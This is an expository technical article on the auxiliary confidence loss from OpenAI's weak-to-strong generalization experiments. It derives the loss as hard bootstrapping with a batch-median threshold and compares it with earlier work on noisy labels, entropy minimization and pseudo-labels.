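# The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training, read as hard bootstrapping with a threshold

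## The weak-to-strong experiment and the problem of copied errors

The auxiliary confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective of a neural network that learns from unreliable labels. It pulls the network towards its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. A team at OpenAI introduced it in December 2023 to help a large language model learn a task from answers produced by a much smaller one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes the experiments and relates the loss to bootstrapping, an older family of methods for learning from noisy labels. Understanding the design of the loss requires knowing how the experiment works, and in particular how its labels go wrong.

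### Why a small model stands in for people

Developers steer chat assistants mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so their ratings would contain mistakes, and developers would have to train on them anyway. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

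In 2023 nobody could study that situation directly, because no model was far more capable than its human judges. The OpenAI team therefore used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system, which preserves the gap in ability. This also makes the research quick, because the setup works with any pair of models and any task with known answers, and nobody has to wait for human annotators.

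The experiment is still a substitute for humans supervising stronger models, and Burns and colleagues name two ways it may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, including human mistakes, whereas a large model of 2023 had little reason to learn how a small model errs. Copying the supervisor's errors may therefore be a bigger problem later than it is in the experiment. Second, during pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns from a huge body of general text. That text contains human-level answers to questions much like the test questions, so the right answers may be unusually easy to draw out of the model.

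### Three models and one score

For each text dataset, Burns and colleagues split the training examples in half, keeping related examples, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half. They finetuned a small pretrained model (trained it briefly on a specific task) using the true labels of one half. This model, the weak supervisor, then answered the questions in the other half, and its answers, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels. If it had labeled the examples it trained on, it could have repeated true answers from memory, and the labels would have been more accurate than its answers to new questions.

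The strong student is a larger pretrained model that learns the task from the weak labels alone. For comparison, the team also finetuned the same large model on true labels. This second version, called the strong ceiling, is the reference for the best result the large model could reach. All the models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is thus a small model in this series, not GPT-2 itself.

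The team scored the student against true labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates. It also consulted those labels many times while developing its methods. As a safeguard, it held out GPT-4 and about half of the text datasets throughout the project.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 70% of test questions correctly, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

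PGR and accuracy can rank students differently. In a side experiment on images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor; it was right 56.6% of the time. They trained simple classifiers on top of two stronger networks that had been pretrained without class labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 0.58. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was about 0.42. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%, a one-point change in the student's test accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

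Researchers still use PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's staff spent a week on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small open-weights models, and that a group of AI agents then raised it to 0.97. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production".

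### Logits, labels and cross-entropy

Each question in the text tasks has two possible answers, class 0 and class 1. A model's last layer produces a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any number. The model's probabilities depend only on z, the class 1 logit minus the class 0 logit. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into the probability of class 1, so z = 2 gives p = 0.88, z = 0 gives 0.50 and z = −2 gives 0.12.

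A soft label is a probability, and a hard label is 0 or 1. If the supervisor puts 0.7 on class 1, the soft label is 0.7 and the hard label is 1.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction p fits a label y:

CE = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the student's probability p is 0.8, its cross-entropy loss is 0.22 against a hard label of 1, 1.61 against a hard label of 0, and 0.64 against a soft label of 0.7. With the soft label, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. A soft label therefore trains the student to match the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its answers. Burns and colleagues write f(x) for the student's probability on an example x and f_w(x) for the weak label. Naive finetuning minimizes the cross-entropy between the two, with no additional loss term.

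### The tasks

For text classification, the team converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into two-class questions. A multiple-choice question, for example, becomes a set of question–answer pairs, each marked right or wrong. The test sets have equal numbers of both classes, so random guessing is 50% accurate. The supervisor supplies soft labels.

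The chess puzzles come from lichess.org, and the model has to write out the best next move in a given position. Each label is the single move to which the supervisor gives the highest probability, so the task is not binary and has no soft labels.

In the reward modeling step of RLHF, a model learns to predict which of two assistant replies a person preferred. The team used OpenAI's proprietary comparison data for ChatGPT. The model gives each reply a logit, and the sigmoid of the second logit minus the first is its predicted probability that the person preferred the second reply. For example, logits of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.73. The weak label is the probability the supervisor computes this way.

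### How a student comes to copy mistakes

Naive finetuning trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, including the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data the student should imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would give it the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. Pretraining makes this outcome less likely, because a large model has probably already formed internal representations that suit the task. In that case the weak labels need only indicate which task it is, and the student can do better than its labels.

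The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit z is p − y, where p is the student's probability for class 1 and y is the weak label, so confidently wrong labels push the student hardest towards the wrong answer. If the student correctly puts 0.9 on class 1 and the weak label is 0.2, the gradient is 0.7. With a hesitant label of 0.6, it is 0.3.

Whether wrong labels harm the student depends on whether the errors form a pattern. Imagine two supervisors that classify film reviews as positive or negative, each with 70% accuracy. The first mislabels 30 reviews in 100 at random. About seven labels in ten are then correct within any group of similar reviews, so a student that fits the labels as well as possible assigns a probability of about 0.7 to the true class, and its answer is right every time. The second supervisor labels every plain review correctly and every sarcastic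 review incorrectly, and 30 of the 100 reviews are sarcastic. Because its labels on sarcastic reviews are consistently wrong, more data only reinforces the error, and a student that fits the labels perfectly stays at 70% accuracy.

Researchers call label noise class-conditional if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, as with random flips, and input-dependent (or instance-dependent) if it also depends on the particular example. A weak model's labels have input-dependent noise because its errors come from the limits of its ability. Human labels often do too. According to *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), annotators tend to mislabel difficult examples more often.

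*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tested whether label errors depend only on the type of garment in Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photos with labels taken from the surrounding web text. If they did, no classifier could have predicted the noisy labels with an error rate much below 38%. A standard network had an error rate of 16% on photos it had not trained on, so it must have learned to predict some of the label errors.

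They then built label noise that depended on the input. They trained a network on clean images, found the examples on which it gave the most probability to a wrong class, and switched their labels to that class, which is similar to what a weak supervisor does. Other networks fitted these errors more easily than the same number of random flips, and their best test accuracy during training was much lower than with random flips. On handwritten digits, ordinary cross-entropy training ended at 85.6% accuracy with 20% of the labels wrong and at 65.8% with 40% wrong, only about six points above the accuracy of the labels. However, these were small image classifiers trained from scratch, without the pretraining that a strong student has.

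Burns and colleagues made the comparison on SciQ, a set of science questions, representing each question by the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 series. The supervisors were linear classifiers that saw only some of these features. The student saw all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on its supervisors. When the team replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to give the same accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels. When they added random flips to one supervisor's labels, the student reached roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the learnable ones.

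*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student inherits exactly the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, which is worse than the labels it learned from. By itself, this would put a large student at a disadvantage, since a larger model can represent more of the supervisor's errors. But short training on limited data helps the student, as does whatever pretraining has already made easy for it.

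Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without further assumptions no method can push the worst-case error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy samples requires either clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. A strong student has no clean samples, so any method that lifts it above its supervisor depends on pretraining having made the true task easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. The student can also be held back by weak labels that carry no information about parts of the task beyond the supervisor's ability, which *Trust Functions* (2026) lists among the causes identified by recent theory.

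Burns and colleagues wanted the student to "learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate its mistakes". Their auxiliary confidence loss reduces the weight on the penalty for departing from the weak label and adds a penalty for departing from the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Where the label and the student agree, the student becomes more confident. Where they disagree, the student's answer offsets some or all of the label's pull, so the student can settle on the right answer even when the label is wrong. But the loss is computed without the true answers, so it reinforces the student's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. It can only be expected to help if the student is right more often than wrong on the questions where it disagrees with its supervisor.

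## The loss written as hard bootstrapping

Burns and colleagues give the formula for their loss in an appendix:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t)

As before, f is the student's probability for class 1 and f_w is the weak label. The hardened prediction f̂_t is 1 if f is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, divides the loss between the weak label and the hardened prediction. In the experiments, t varies from batch to batch and α rises early in training. To keep the algebra below simple, α is constant and t is 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

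Burns and colleagues write cross-entropy with the prediction first and the target second, while many textbooks use the opposite order. The order matters because cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the prediction and uses the target only as a weight. Swapping these roles gives reverse cross-entropy. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) combines the confidence term with both versions, using models from the small GPT-2 series, and reports that the reverse version consistently produces the better student. The OpenAI experiments use the standard version, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates in the same notation.

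### Two penalties or one corrected label

The formula looks like two separate penalties, but it equals a single cross-entropy against a blended label. The reason is that cross-entropy is linear in its target. To see this, collect the terms that contain the target y:

CE(f, y) = −[y · ln f + (1 − y) · ln(1 − f)]
= −ln(1 − f) − y · [ln f − ln(1 − f)]
= −ln(1 − f) − y · z

The last line uses the fact that the logit z equals ln f − ln(1 − f), which is the sigmoid function run backwards. For a given prediction, f and z are fixed numbers, so a graph of the loss against y is a straight line with slope −z. Now put this form into both halves of the loss:

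(1 − α) · [−ln(1 − f) − f_w · z] + α · [−ln(1 − f) − f̂_t · z]
= −ln(1 − f) − [(1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t] · z
= CE(f, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t)

The two copies of −ln(1 − f) merge into one because the weights 1 − α and α add up to 1. The last line is the second equation in the appendix.

As a numerical check, suppose the student gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, the weak label is 0.2 and α is 0.5. The student's hardened prediction is 1. Its cross-entropy is 1.03 against the weak label and 0.36 against its own hardened prediction, and the average of the two is 0.70. The blended target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the student's cross-entropy against that target is also 0.70.

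The second form is easier to understand because it shows the student training with ordinary cross-entropy on labels edited according to its current predictions. In the example, training replaces a label of 0.2 with one of 0.6. EleutherAI's interpretability team writes out the same equality and describes the effect as averaging the supervisor's soft labels with the student's hardened predictions. Burns and colleagues call the second form a "self-bootstrapping loss" and trace it to work on label noise by Reed and colleagues in 2014, which Arazo and colleagues extended in 2019.

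### The original bootstrapping losses

*Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) addresses the problem that labels for image recognition were becoming less reliable as training sets grew. Annotators missed objects in crowded scenes and disagreed about matters of judgment, such as the emotion on a face. Ordinary training treats every label as correct. If a dataset has two similar photos of people and an annotator labeled the people in only one, the network has to learn a spurious difference between the photos to fit the labels.

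Reed and colleagues base their remedy on perceptual consistency, their term for the idea that a network should make the same prediction for inputs with similar internal features. A label that contradicts the network's prediction may therefore be wrong, and the network can in effect relabel the example during training. Better labels improve the network, which then gets better at detecting wrong labels. They also warn that a learner that gives its labels too little weight could end up as "a delusional agent".

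The name bootstrapping comes partly from the phrase about pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps and partly from a 1995 program by Yarowsky that learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The program started from a few labeled example sentences, used them to label more, drew new rules from those and repeated the process.

Reed and colleagues tested two versions of the loss. With a minus sign in front, which their general formulas leave out, they read:

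L_soft = −Σ_k [β · t_k + (1 − β) · q_k] · ln q_k

L_hard = −Σ_k [β · t_k + (1 − β) · z_k] · ln q_k

The sum runs over the classes. The network's probability for class k is q_k, and t_k is 1 for the class that the label names and 0 for every other class. The weight β is the share of the target that comes from the label, and the rest comes from the network's own prediction. In hard bootstrapping, that prediction is z_k (not a logit), which is 1 for the class to which the network gives the highest probability and 0 for the rest. Soft bootstrapping uses the probabilities q_k instead. Multiplying the network's logits by a number T before converting them into probabilities gives the soft version at T = 1 and approaches the hard version as T grows.

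The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Reed and colleagues picked a fixed scrambling of the ten digit labels, for instance changing every 3 to a 7, and applied it to a varying share of the training examples. A small network did best with β = 0.8 for hard bootstrapping and 0.95 for soft. Hard bootstrapping gave a large improvement over ordinary training and came close to the best method tested, a more complicated one that learns which labels tend to replace which. Soft bootstrapping helped a little when a large share of the labels was wrong, and otherwise hardly at all.

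This noise depends only on an example's true class, unlike a weak supervisor's errors, so the digit experiment is limited evidence about how bootstrapping handles those errors.

The second test was emotion recognition on the Toronto Faces Database, which has 112,234 images, 4,178 of them labeled with one of seven emotions. Accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping.

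The largest gain came in detecting people in photographs, where annotators had left many people unmarked. The score was average precision, which is high if a detector finds most of the people with few false alarms. Ordinary training reached 30.9%, soft bootstrapping 43.6% and hard bootstrapping 44.6%. When Reed and colleagues set each detector so that 60% of its detections were correct, the ordinary detector found 14.3% of the people and the one trained with hard bootstrapping found 43.9%.

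An older trick, which drops the network's four most confident detections from the loss, did almost as well, with an average precision of 44.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from no longer penalizing confident predictions that contradict a label, and rather little from reinforcing them. Omissions are also an especially favorable kind of label error, because the network can be fairly sure which way the labels are wrong.

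On a harder task, detecting objects from 200 categories, the gain was small. Average precision across the categories rose from 39.8% to 40.3% when hard bootstrapping trained the part of the system that proposes where objects are. Using it only for the part that names the objects gave 40.0%, and using it for both parts gave 40.3%.

### Where the match is exact and where it breaks

The symbols of the two papers correspond as follows.

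| Quantity | Burns and colleagues | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for class 1 | f | q_1 |
| Given label | f_w | t_1 |
| Model's own answer, rounded | f̂_t | z_1 |
| Weight of the given label | 1 − α | β |
| Weight of the model's own answer | α | 1 − β |

In a task with two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so class 1 has the higher probability exactly when q_1 is greater than 0.5. This means that z_1 is the same number as f̂_t with t = 0.5. Putting the left-hand symbols into the formula for L_hard gives two terms, one per class:

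L_hard = −[(1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t] · ln f − [1 − (1 − α) · f_w − α · f̂_t] · ln(1 − f)

This is CE(f, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t), so with two classes and a threshold of 0.5 the auxiliary confidence loss is hard bootstrapping. Reed and colleagues had already written out this two-class form for their person detector, which makes a yes-or-no prediction for each candidate location in the image. Their formula thresholds the network's confidence at 0.5.

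The identity with hard bootstrapping holds only when t is 0.5. Suppose t is 0.8 and the student puts 0.7 on class 1. Hard bootstrapping would round this to 1, because class 1 is more probable, but the confidence loss rounds it to 0. The extra term then pulls the student towards the class it considers less likely. Burns and colleagues set t so that half of each batch lies above it, which moves t away from 0.5 whenever the student's predictions lean towards one class.

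The inputs to the formula also differ. Reed and colleagues used labels of 0 or 1 in 2014, so every label counted the same. The weak labels for the text tasks are probabilities, so a label of 0.4 is easier to overturn than a more confident one of 0.05.

The weight on the model's own answer is also much larger in the OpenAI experiments. Reed and colleagues kept β fixed during training, and their β of 0.8 on the digits corresponds to α = 0.2. They suggested changing the weight over time as future work. Burns and colleagues did this, raising α to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

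Finally, the two kinds of model differ in what they learn before bootstrapping begins. Reed and colleagues first trained the digit network in the ordinary way on the noisy labels and then switched on bootstrapping, which let them use a larger β and reach a good result sooner. The network's predictions therefore came from the same labels that bootstrapping was supposed to correct. A strong student is pretrained before it is given any weak labels, so its disagreement with a label can reflect knowledge that the labels do not contain. This is probably the most important difference, because that knowledge can help bootstrapping correct labels even when their errors follow a pattern.

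### The push on the student's logit

The gradient of cross-entropy on the logit is the prediction minus the target, f − y, and the form derived above, CE = −ln(1 − f) − y · z, shows why. The term −ln(1 − f) equals ln(1 + e^z), whose derivative is e^z / (1 + e^z), which is f again, and the derivative of y · z is y. For the confidence loss the gradient is:

gradient = f − (1 − α) · f_w − α · f̂_t

The hardened prediction also depends on z, but it is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Its derivative is therefore zero, so it acts as a constant.

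The student in the earlier example puts 0.7 on class 1 when the weak label is 0.2. With naive finetuning the target is 0.2 and the gradient is 0.5. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so this pushes the student strongly towards class 0. At α = 0.5 the target is 0.6 and the gradient falls to 0.1, which pushes weakly in the same direction. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.8 and the gradient is −0.1, so the student moves further from the label until its probability for class 1 reaches 0.8.

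The same arithmetic applies when the student is wrong and the weak label is right. Suppose the correct answer is class 1, the weak label is 0.8 and the student puts only 0.3 on class 1. Naive finetuning has a gradient of −0.5, which corrects the student quickly. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.2 and the gradient is 0.1, so training pushes the student further from the correct answer.

The student keeps its answer if the blended target falls on the same side of 0.5 as that answer, and otherwise moves to the label's side. With a label of 0.2 and a student that answers 1, the target is 0.2 + 0.8α, which exceeds 0.5 when α is above 0.375. Below that value, a student trained on this example alone would drift below 0.5, its hardened prediction would flip to 0, and it would settle on the label's side. A label of exactly 0 raises the crossing point to α = 0.5, the highest value for any label.

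The two papers therefore use quite different regimes. At the α of 0.2 that worked best on the digits, a label of 0 gives a target of 0.2 when the model's rounded answer is 1, so the target is still closer to the label. Bootstrapping there only weakens the pull of a bad label, and the correction comes from similar images with good labels. At the final settings of the OpenAI experiments, the target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer (as long as t is 0.5). The weak label then affects only how confident the student becomes.

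### Why the student's answer has to be rounded

Rounding may look like a technical detail. Mixing the label with the student's actual probability, 0.7, would seem gentler and would keep more information. But suppose the training code treats that probability as a fixed target, as it would any other label. The target is (1 − α) · f_w + α · f, and the gradient becomes:

f − (1 − α) · f_w − α · f = (1 − α) · (f − f_w)

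This is the gradient of naive finetuning multiplied by 1 − α, because a target equal to the student's own prediction adds no gradient. In the example it is 0.25 at α = 0.5 and 0.125 at α = 0.75, always in the direction of the label. The student still settles at f = f_w, supervisor errors included. Every example's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the extra term does not separate right labels from wrong ones and only acts like a lower learning rate. With an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales its steps to the typical size of the gradient, even that effect largely disappears.

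The alternative is to let the gradient flow through the target as well. The extra term is then α · H(f), where H is the entropy of the student's prediction:

H(f) = −f · ln f − (1 − f) · ln(1 − f)

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is highest, at 0.69, when f is 0.5 and falls to zero when f is 0 or 1, so penalizing it makes the student more confident. EleutherAI derives this form too. The derivative of H with respect to the logit is −z · f · (1 − f), which gives a total gradient of:

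(1 − α) · (f − f_w) − α · z · f · (1 − f)

When the student's probability is 0.7 and the weak label is 0.2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit is 0.16 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.75 it is about −0.01, because the entropy penalty roughly cancels the label term.

So the entropy penalty can also hold a student to its own answer, but its pull is strongest at different levels of confidence. The table below gives the pull towards class 1 that each method adds for a student already leaning towards class 1, before multiplication by α. This pull is 1 − f for the hardened target and z · f · (1 − f) for the entropy penalty.

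| Student's probability for class 1 | Hardened target | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The hardened target acts most strongly on examples where the student is barely decided, and the entropy penalty almost ignores them. Hardening therefore turns a slight preference into a firm answer, which is useful when slight preferences are mostly right and harmful when they are not. Burns and colleagues tried the entropy penalty as well, and it generally did less well than the hardened version in finetuning. The difference in the first rows of the table may be part of the reason, though they did not test this. (Their appendix prints the penalty as f · ln f + (1 − f) · ln(1 − f), which is the entropy with its sign reversed. Minimizing that would push f towards 0.5, so the sign is presumably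 a slip.)

In their 2014 paper, Reed and colleagues state that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to an entropy penalty, which holds only if the gradient flows through the target. Yet they also describe training as alternating between generating targets and updating the network to fit them, which sounds like fixed targets. With fixed targets, soft bootstrapping would amount to ordinary training with smaller steps. It is hard to see how that could have raised person detection from 30.9% to 43.6%, so the gradient probably did flow through the target.

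Burns and colleagues also tried a target that is not rounded and whose value is held fixed. They multiplied the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for each class and rescaled the products to add up to 1, which adds the two logits. A label below 0.5 has a negative logit, so the target is always lower than the student's current probability, and the push is always towards the label's class. In the running example the target is 0.37 and the gradient is 0.33. When the student is confident, the gradient is much smaller than in naive finetuning (0.03 compared with 0.79 at f = 0.99). A confident student therefore moves more slowly towards a wrong label, but unlike the hardened version, this loss can never push the student away from one. It beat naive finetuning on two text datasets and did worse than the confidence loss.

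*Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) cites earlier results in which soft targets beat hard (rounded) ones because they reduced overfitting to noisy labels. There, a separate teacher model supplies the targets. Its probabilities differ from the student's, so the gradient does not vanish, and the teacher's uncertainty is useful information. In the confidence loss, this part of the target comes from the student itself, so the argument for soft labels does not carry over.

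### Entropy minimization and pseudo-labels

The entropy penalty is older than bootstrapping for deep networks. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed it for problems in which only some of the training examples have labels. Their criterion amounts to minimizing

(cross-entropy on the labeled examples) + λ · (entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled examples)

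where λ sets the influence of the unlabeled data. An unlabeled example cannot by itself indicate where one class ends and another begins, so learning from it requires an assumption. Grandvalet and Bengio assume that the classes overlap little, in which case a good classifier should be confident almost everywhere. Penalizing uncertain predictions moves the boundary between the classes away from crowded regions of the data and into sparse ones.

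They tested this on artificial data with two classes in 50 dimensions, varying how much the classes overlapped and how many examples had labels. Averaged over 75 set-ups, a simple classifier had an error rate of 14.9% when it used only the labeled examples, 14.1% with the entropy penalty, and 10.4% when every label was known. The unlabeled data helped mostly when the classes were well separated, as the assumption predicts. On photographs of facial expressions, the penalty lowered the error from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty.

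In one test, Grandvalet and Bengio deliberately broke the assumption by using data that formed two clusters, with the true boundary running through the middle of each. The penalty did no harm because they chose λ by checking candidate values against held-out labels, which gave values close to zero. A developer in the weak-to-strong setting lacks this safeguard, because the only labels available for the check come from the supervisor, and checking against them would favor students that copy the supervisor's errors.

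*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) used rounding for the same purpose. For each unlabeled example, the network trains on the class it predicts with the highest probability, as if that were the true label. It recomputes these pseudo-labels after every weight update. This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Yarowsky's 1995 program is an early example.

On MNIST with 100 labeled digits, pseudo-labels lowered the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%. With 3,000 labeled digits, the error fell from 3.72% to 2.80%. Lee also pretrained the network to reconstruct corrupted images before training it on any labels, which lowered the error with 100 labeled digits to 10.49%. This fits the argument about strong students, since a model's own predictions are better training targets when pretraining has already given it useful features.

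Lee describes pseudo-labels as "in effect equivalent to Entropy Regularization", and found that the average entropy on test digits fell from 0.032 to 0.011. Grandvalet and Bengio likewise treat self-training as the special case λ = 1. The equivalence is loose. Both methods reward confidence and both penalties are zero when f is 0 or 1, but their gradients differ, as the table shows.

When t is 0.5, the second term of the confidence loss, CE(f, f̂_t), is Lee's pseudo-label term. The loss of Burns and colleagues therefore uses every training example both as a labeled example, with weight 1 − α, and as an unlabeled example, with weight α. Lee gives the pseudo-label term a final weight of 3 and the labeled term a weight of 1, which is the same ratio that α = 0.75 produces.

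Lee's labeled digits were correct, whereas the labeled half of the confidence loss carries the supervisor's errors, which the student's answers serve to correct. Burns and colleagues cite two theoretical papers from 2020 which show that self-training can reduce the bias of a supervising model. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyzes a simpler procedure, in which a model trains on noisy labels, predicts a hard label for each example and then trains again on those predictions, and proves that the second round can improve accuracy. The paper recommends the procedure for label differential privacy, where developers add random noise to labels to protect the people behind them, but a weak model's mistakes are not random in this way.

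Retraining also keeps its predicted labels fixed during the second round. In the confidence loss, the target changes with the student at every step, so an early mistake enters the targets for later steps. It would be especially damaging for the student to assign every example to class 1 with complete certainty. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, this brings the second term of the loss to zero, leaving only the weak labels, at a reduced weight of 1 − α, to correct the student.

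## The threshold that splits each batch in half

Burns and colleagues guard against this collapse by resetting the threshold t for every batch so that the student's probability for class 1 exceeds t on exactly half of the examples. Their text tasks use batches of 32, so the 16 examples with the highest probabilities get a hardened prediction of 1 and the other 16 get 0. The hardened prediction therefore depends on an example's rank within its batch, not on whether its probability is above 0.5.

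### A batch of eight

Suppose a batch has eight examples, and the student's probabilities for class 1 are 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.90. The median is 0.58, halfway between the fourth and fifth values. The example at 0.55 falls below the median and gets a hardened prediction of 0. Plain hard bootstrapping would give it a 1, so the batch would have five 1s instead of four.

Using the batch median as the threshold can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the student gives class 1 a probability of 0.55 and the weak label is 0.8, so both models lean towards class 1. With t fixed at 0.5 and α = 0.5, the blended target is 0.9 and the gradient on the logit is −0.35, which pushes the student towards class 1. If t is instead the batch median and the median is above 0.55, the target is 0.4 and the gradient is 0.15, which pushes the student towards class 0. At α = 0.75 the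 target falls to 0.2 and the gradient rises to 0.35. Training can therefore push the student towards switching from an answer it shares with its supervisor, which cannot happen when t is 0.5.

The justification is that if four of the eight examples belong to each class, at least one of the five above 0.5 is misclassified, most likely the one at 0.55. The rule relies on the student's ranking of the examples and corrects its cutoff between the classes.

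### Why a balanced split prevents collapse

Burns and colleagues describe the rule as a prior over the distribution of labels, meaning an assumption, independent of the individual examples, about how common each class is. Here the assumption is that the classes are equally common.

The prior affects how the loss responds when every logit in the batch rises by the same small amount. The gradient of CE(f, f̂_t) with respect to one logit is f − f̂_t, so the second term of the loss, averaged over the batch, changes in proportion to the mean of f minus the mean of f̂_t. In the batch of eight, the mean of f is 0.586. With a fixed threshold, the mean of f̂_t is 5/8, or 0.625, and the difference is −0.039. Training then raises all the probabilities, which can carry more examples over 0.5 and raise the mean target again, so a slight lean towards class 1 can grow. With the median, the mean target is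 always 0.5 and the difference is 0.086, so training lowers the probabilities until they average 0.5.

Even if the student gives every example a probability of about 0.99, the median rule still assigns a target of 0 to half of them. Each of those examples has a loss of 4.6, so the second term averages 2.3, compared with 0.01 under a fixed threshold. The term can reach zero only if the student assigns half of the batch to each class with complete certainty.

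A student could easily start out favoring one class. Burns and colleagues replace the model's last layer with a two-way classifier initialized with the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so early predictions may favor whichever digit the pretrained model assigns a higher probability after the text. Favoring one class can also lower the final score, because the test sets are balanced. A student that puts 65% of the test questions in class 1 gets at least 15% of them wrong, even if it ranks them perfectly.

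### What the rule costs

A balanced dataset does not guarantee balanced batches. If each of the 32 examples in a batch is equally likely to belong to either class, the number in class 1 follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Only 14% of batches split exactly 16 to 16.

Now consider a student with a perfect ranking, which gives every class 1 example a higher probability than every class 0 example. In a batch with 20 class 1 examples and 12 class 0 examples, the top 16 all get the correct target, and the remaining four class 1 examples get a 0. In general the number of wrong targets is the distance between the class 1 count and 16. Its average is

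16 · C(32, 16) / 2^32 ≈ 2.24

where C(32, 16) is the number of ways to choose 16 examples out of 32. This is 7% of the targets. About one batch in five has four or more wrong targets. The share shrinks with the square root of the batch size, from 14% in batches of eight to about 3.5% in batches of 128.

A fixed threshold would make no mistakes here if the student's boundary between the classes were at 0.5. But if the student were biased towards class 1 and placed a fifth of the class 0 examples above 0.5, a fixed threshold would get 10% of the targets wrong, always by labelling class 0 examples as class 1. The median rule is the better choice when the student's bias causes more wrong targets than the batch-to-batch noise does.

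The noise, which falls on the examples nearest the boundary, is also milder than its size suggests, because its direction changes at random from batch to batch. An example that always ranks lowest among the class 1 examples gets the wrong target in half of its batches, so its hardened prediction averages 0.5 and carries no information. For borderline examples like this, the weak label therefore largely determines which side of 0.5 the average target falls on. With α = 0.75, the average target is 0.575 for a weak label of 0.8 and 0.425 for a weak label of 0.2.

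Individual updates can still be large when the student is confident. If more than half of a batch is class 1, the threshold assigns the lowest-ranked class 1 example to class 0, even if the student correctly gives it a probability of 0.95. With a weak label of 0.8 and α = 0.75, the target for that example is 0.2 and the gradient is 0.75. With a fixed threshold, the target would be 0.95 and the gradient zero.

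Unbalanced data is a more serious problem. If 80% of the examples belong to class 1, a batch has about 26 class 1 examples on average, and a student with a perfect ranking gets about 30% of its hardened targets wrong. All of these errors label class 1 examples as class 0, so they do not cancel out over time. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset until the two classes were equal. For multiple-choice questions, they kept as many wrong answers as right ones. At the 55% limit, a student with a perfect ranking would get about 8% of the targets wrong, hardly more than with an even split.

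### How much the balancing helped

Burns and colleagues report that the balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, but significantly improved results in a few cases. They add that it is practical only with few classes. With 100 equally common classes, a batch of 32 contains no example of a given class about 72% of the time, so there is no sensible quota to enforce.

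According to a footnote in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization," the choice of one half reflects the prior over classes, and the split should be calculated from the weak model's predictions when the classes are unequal or there are more than two.

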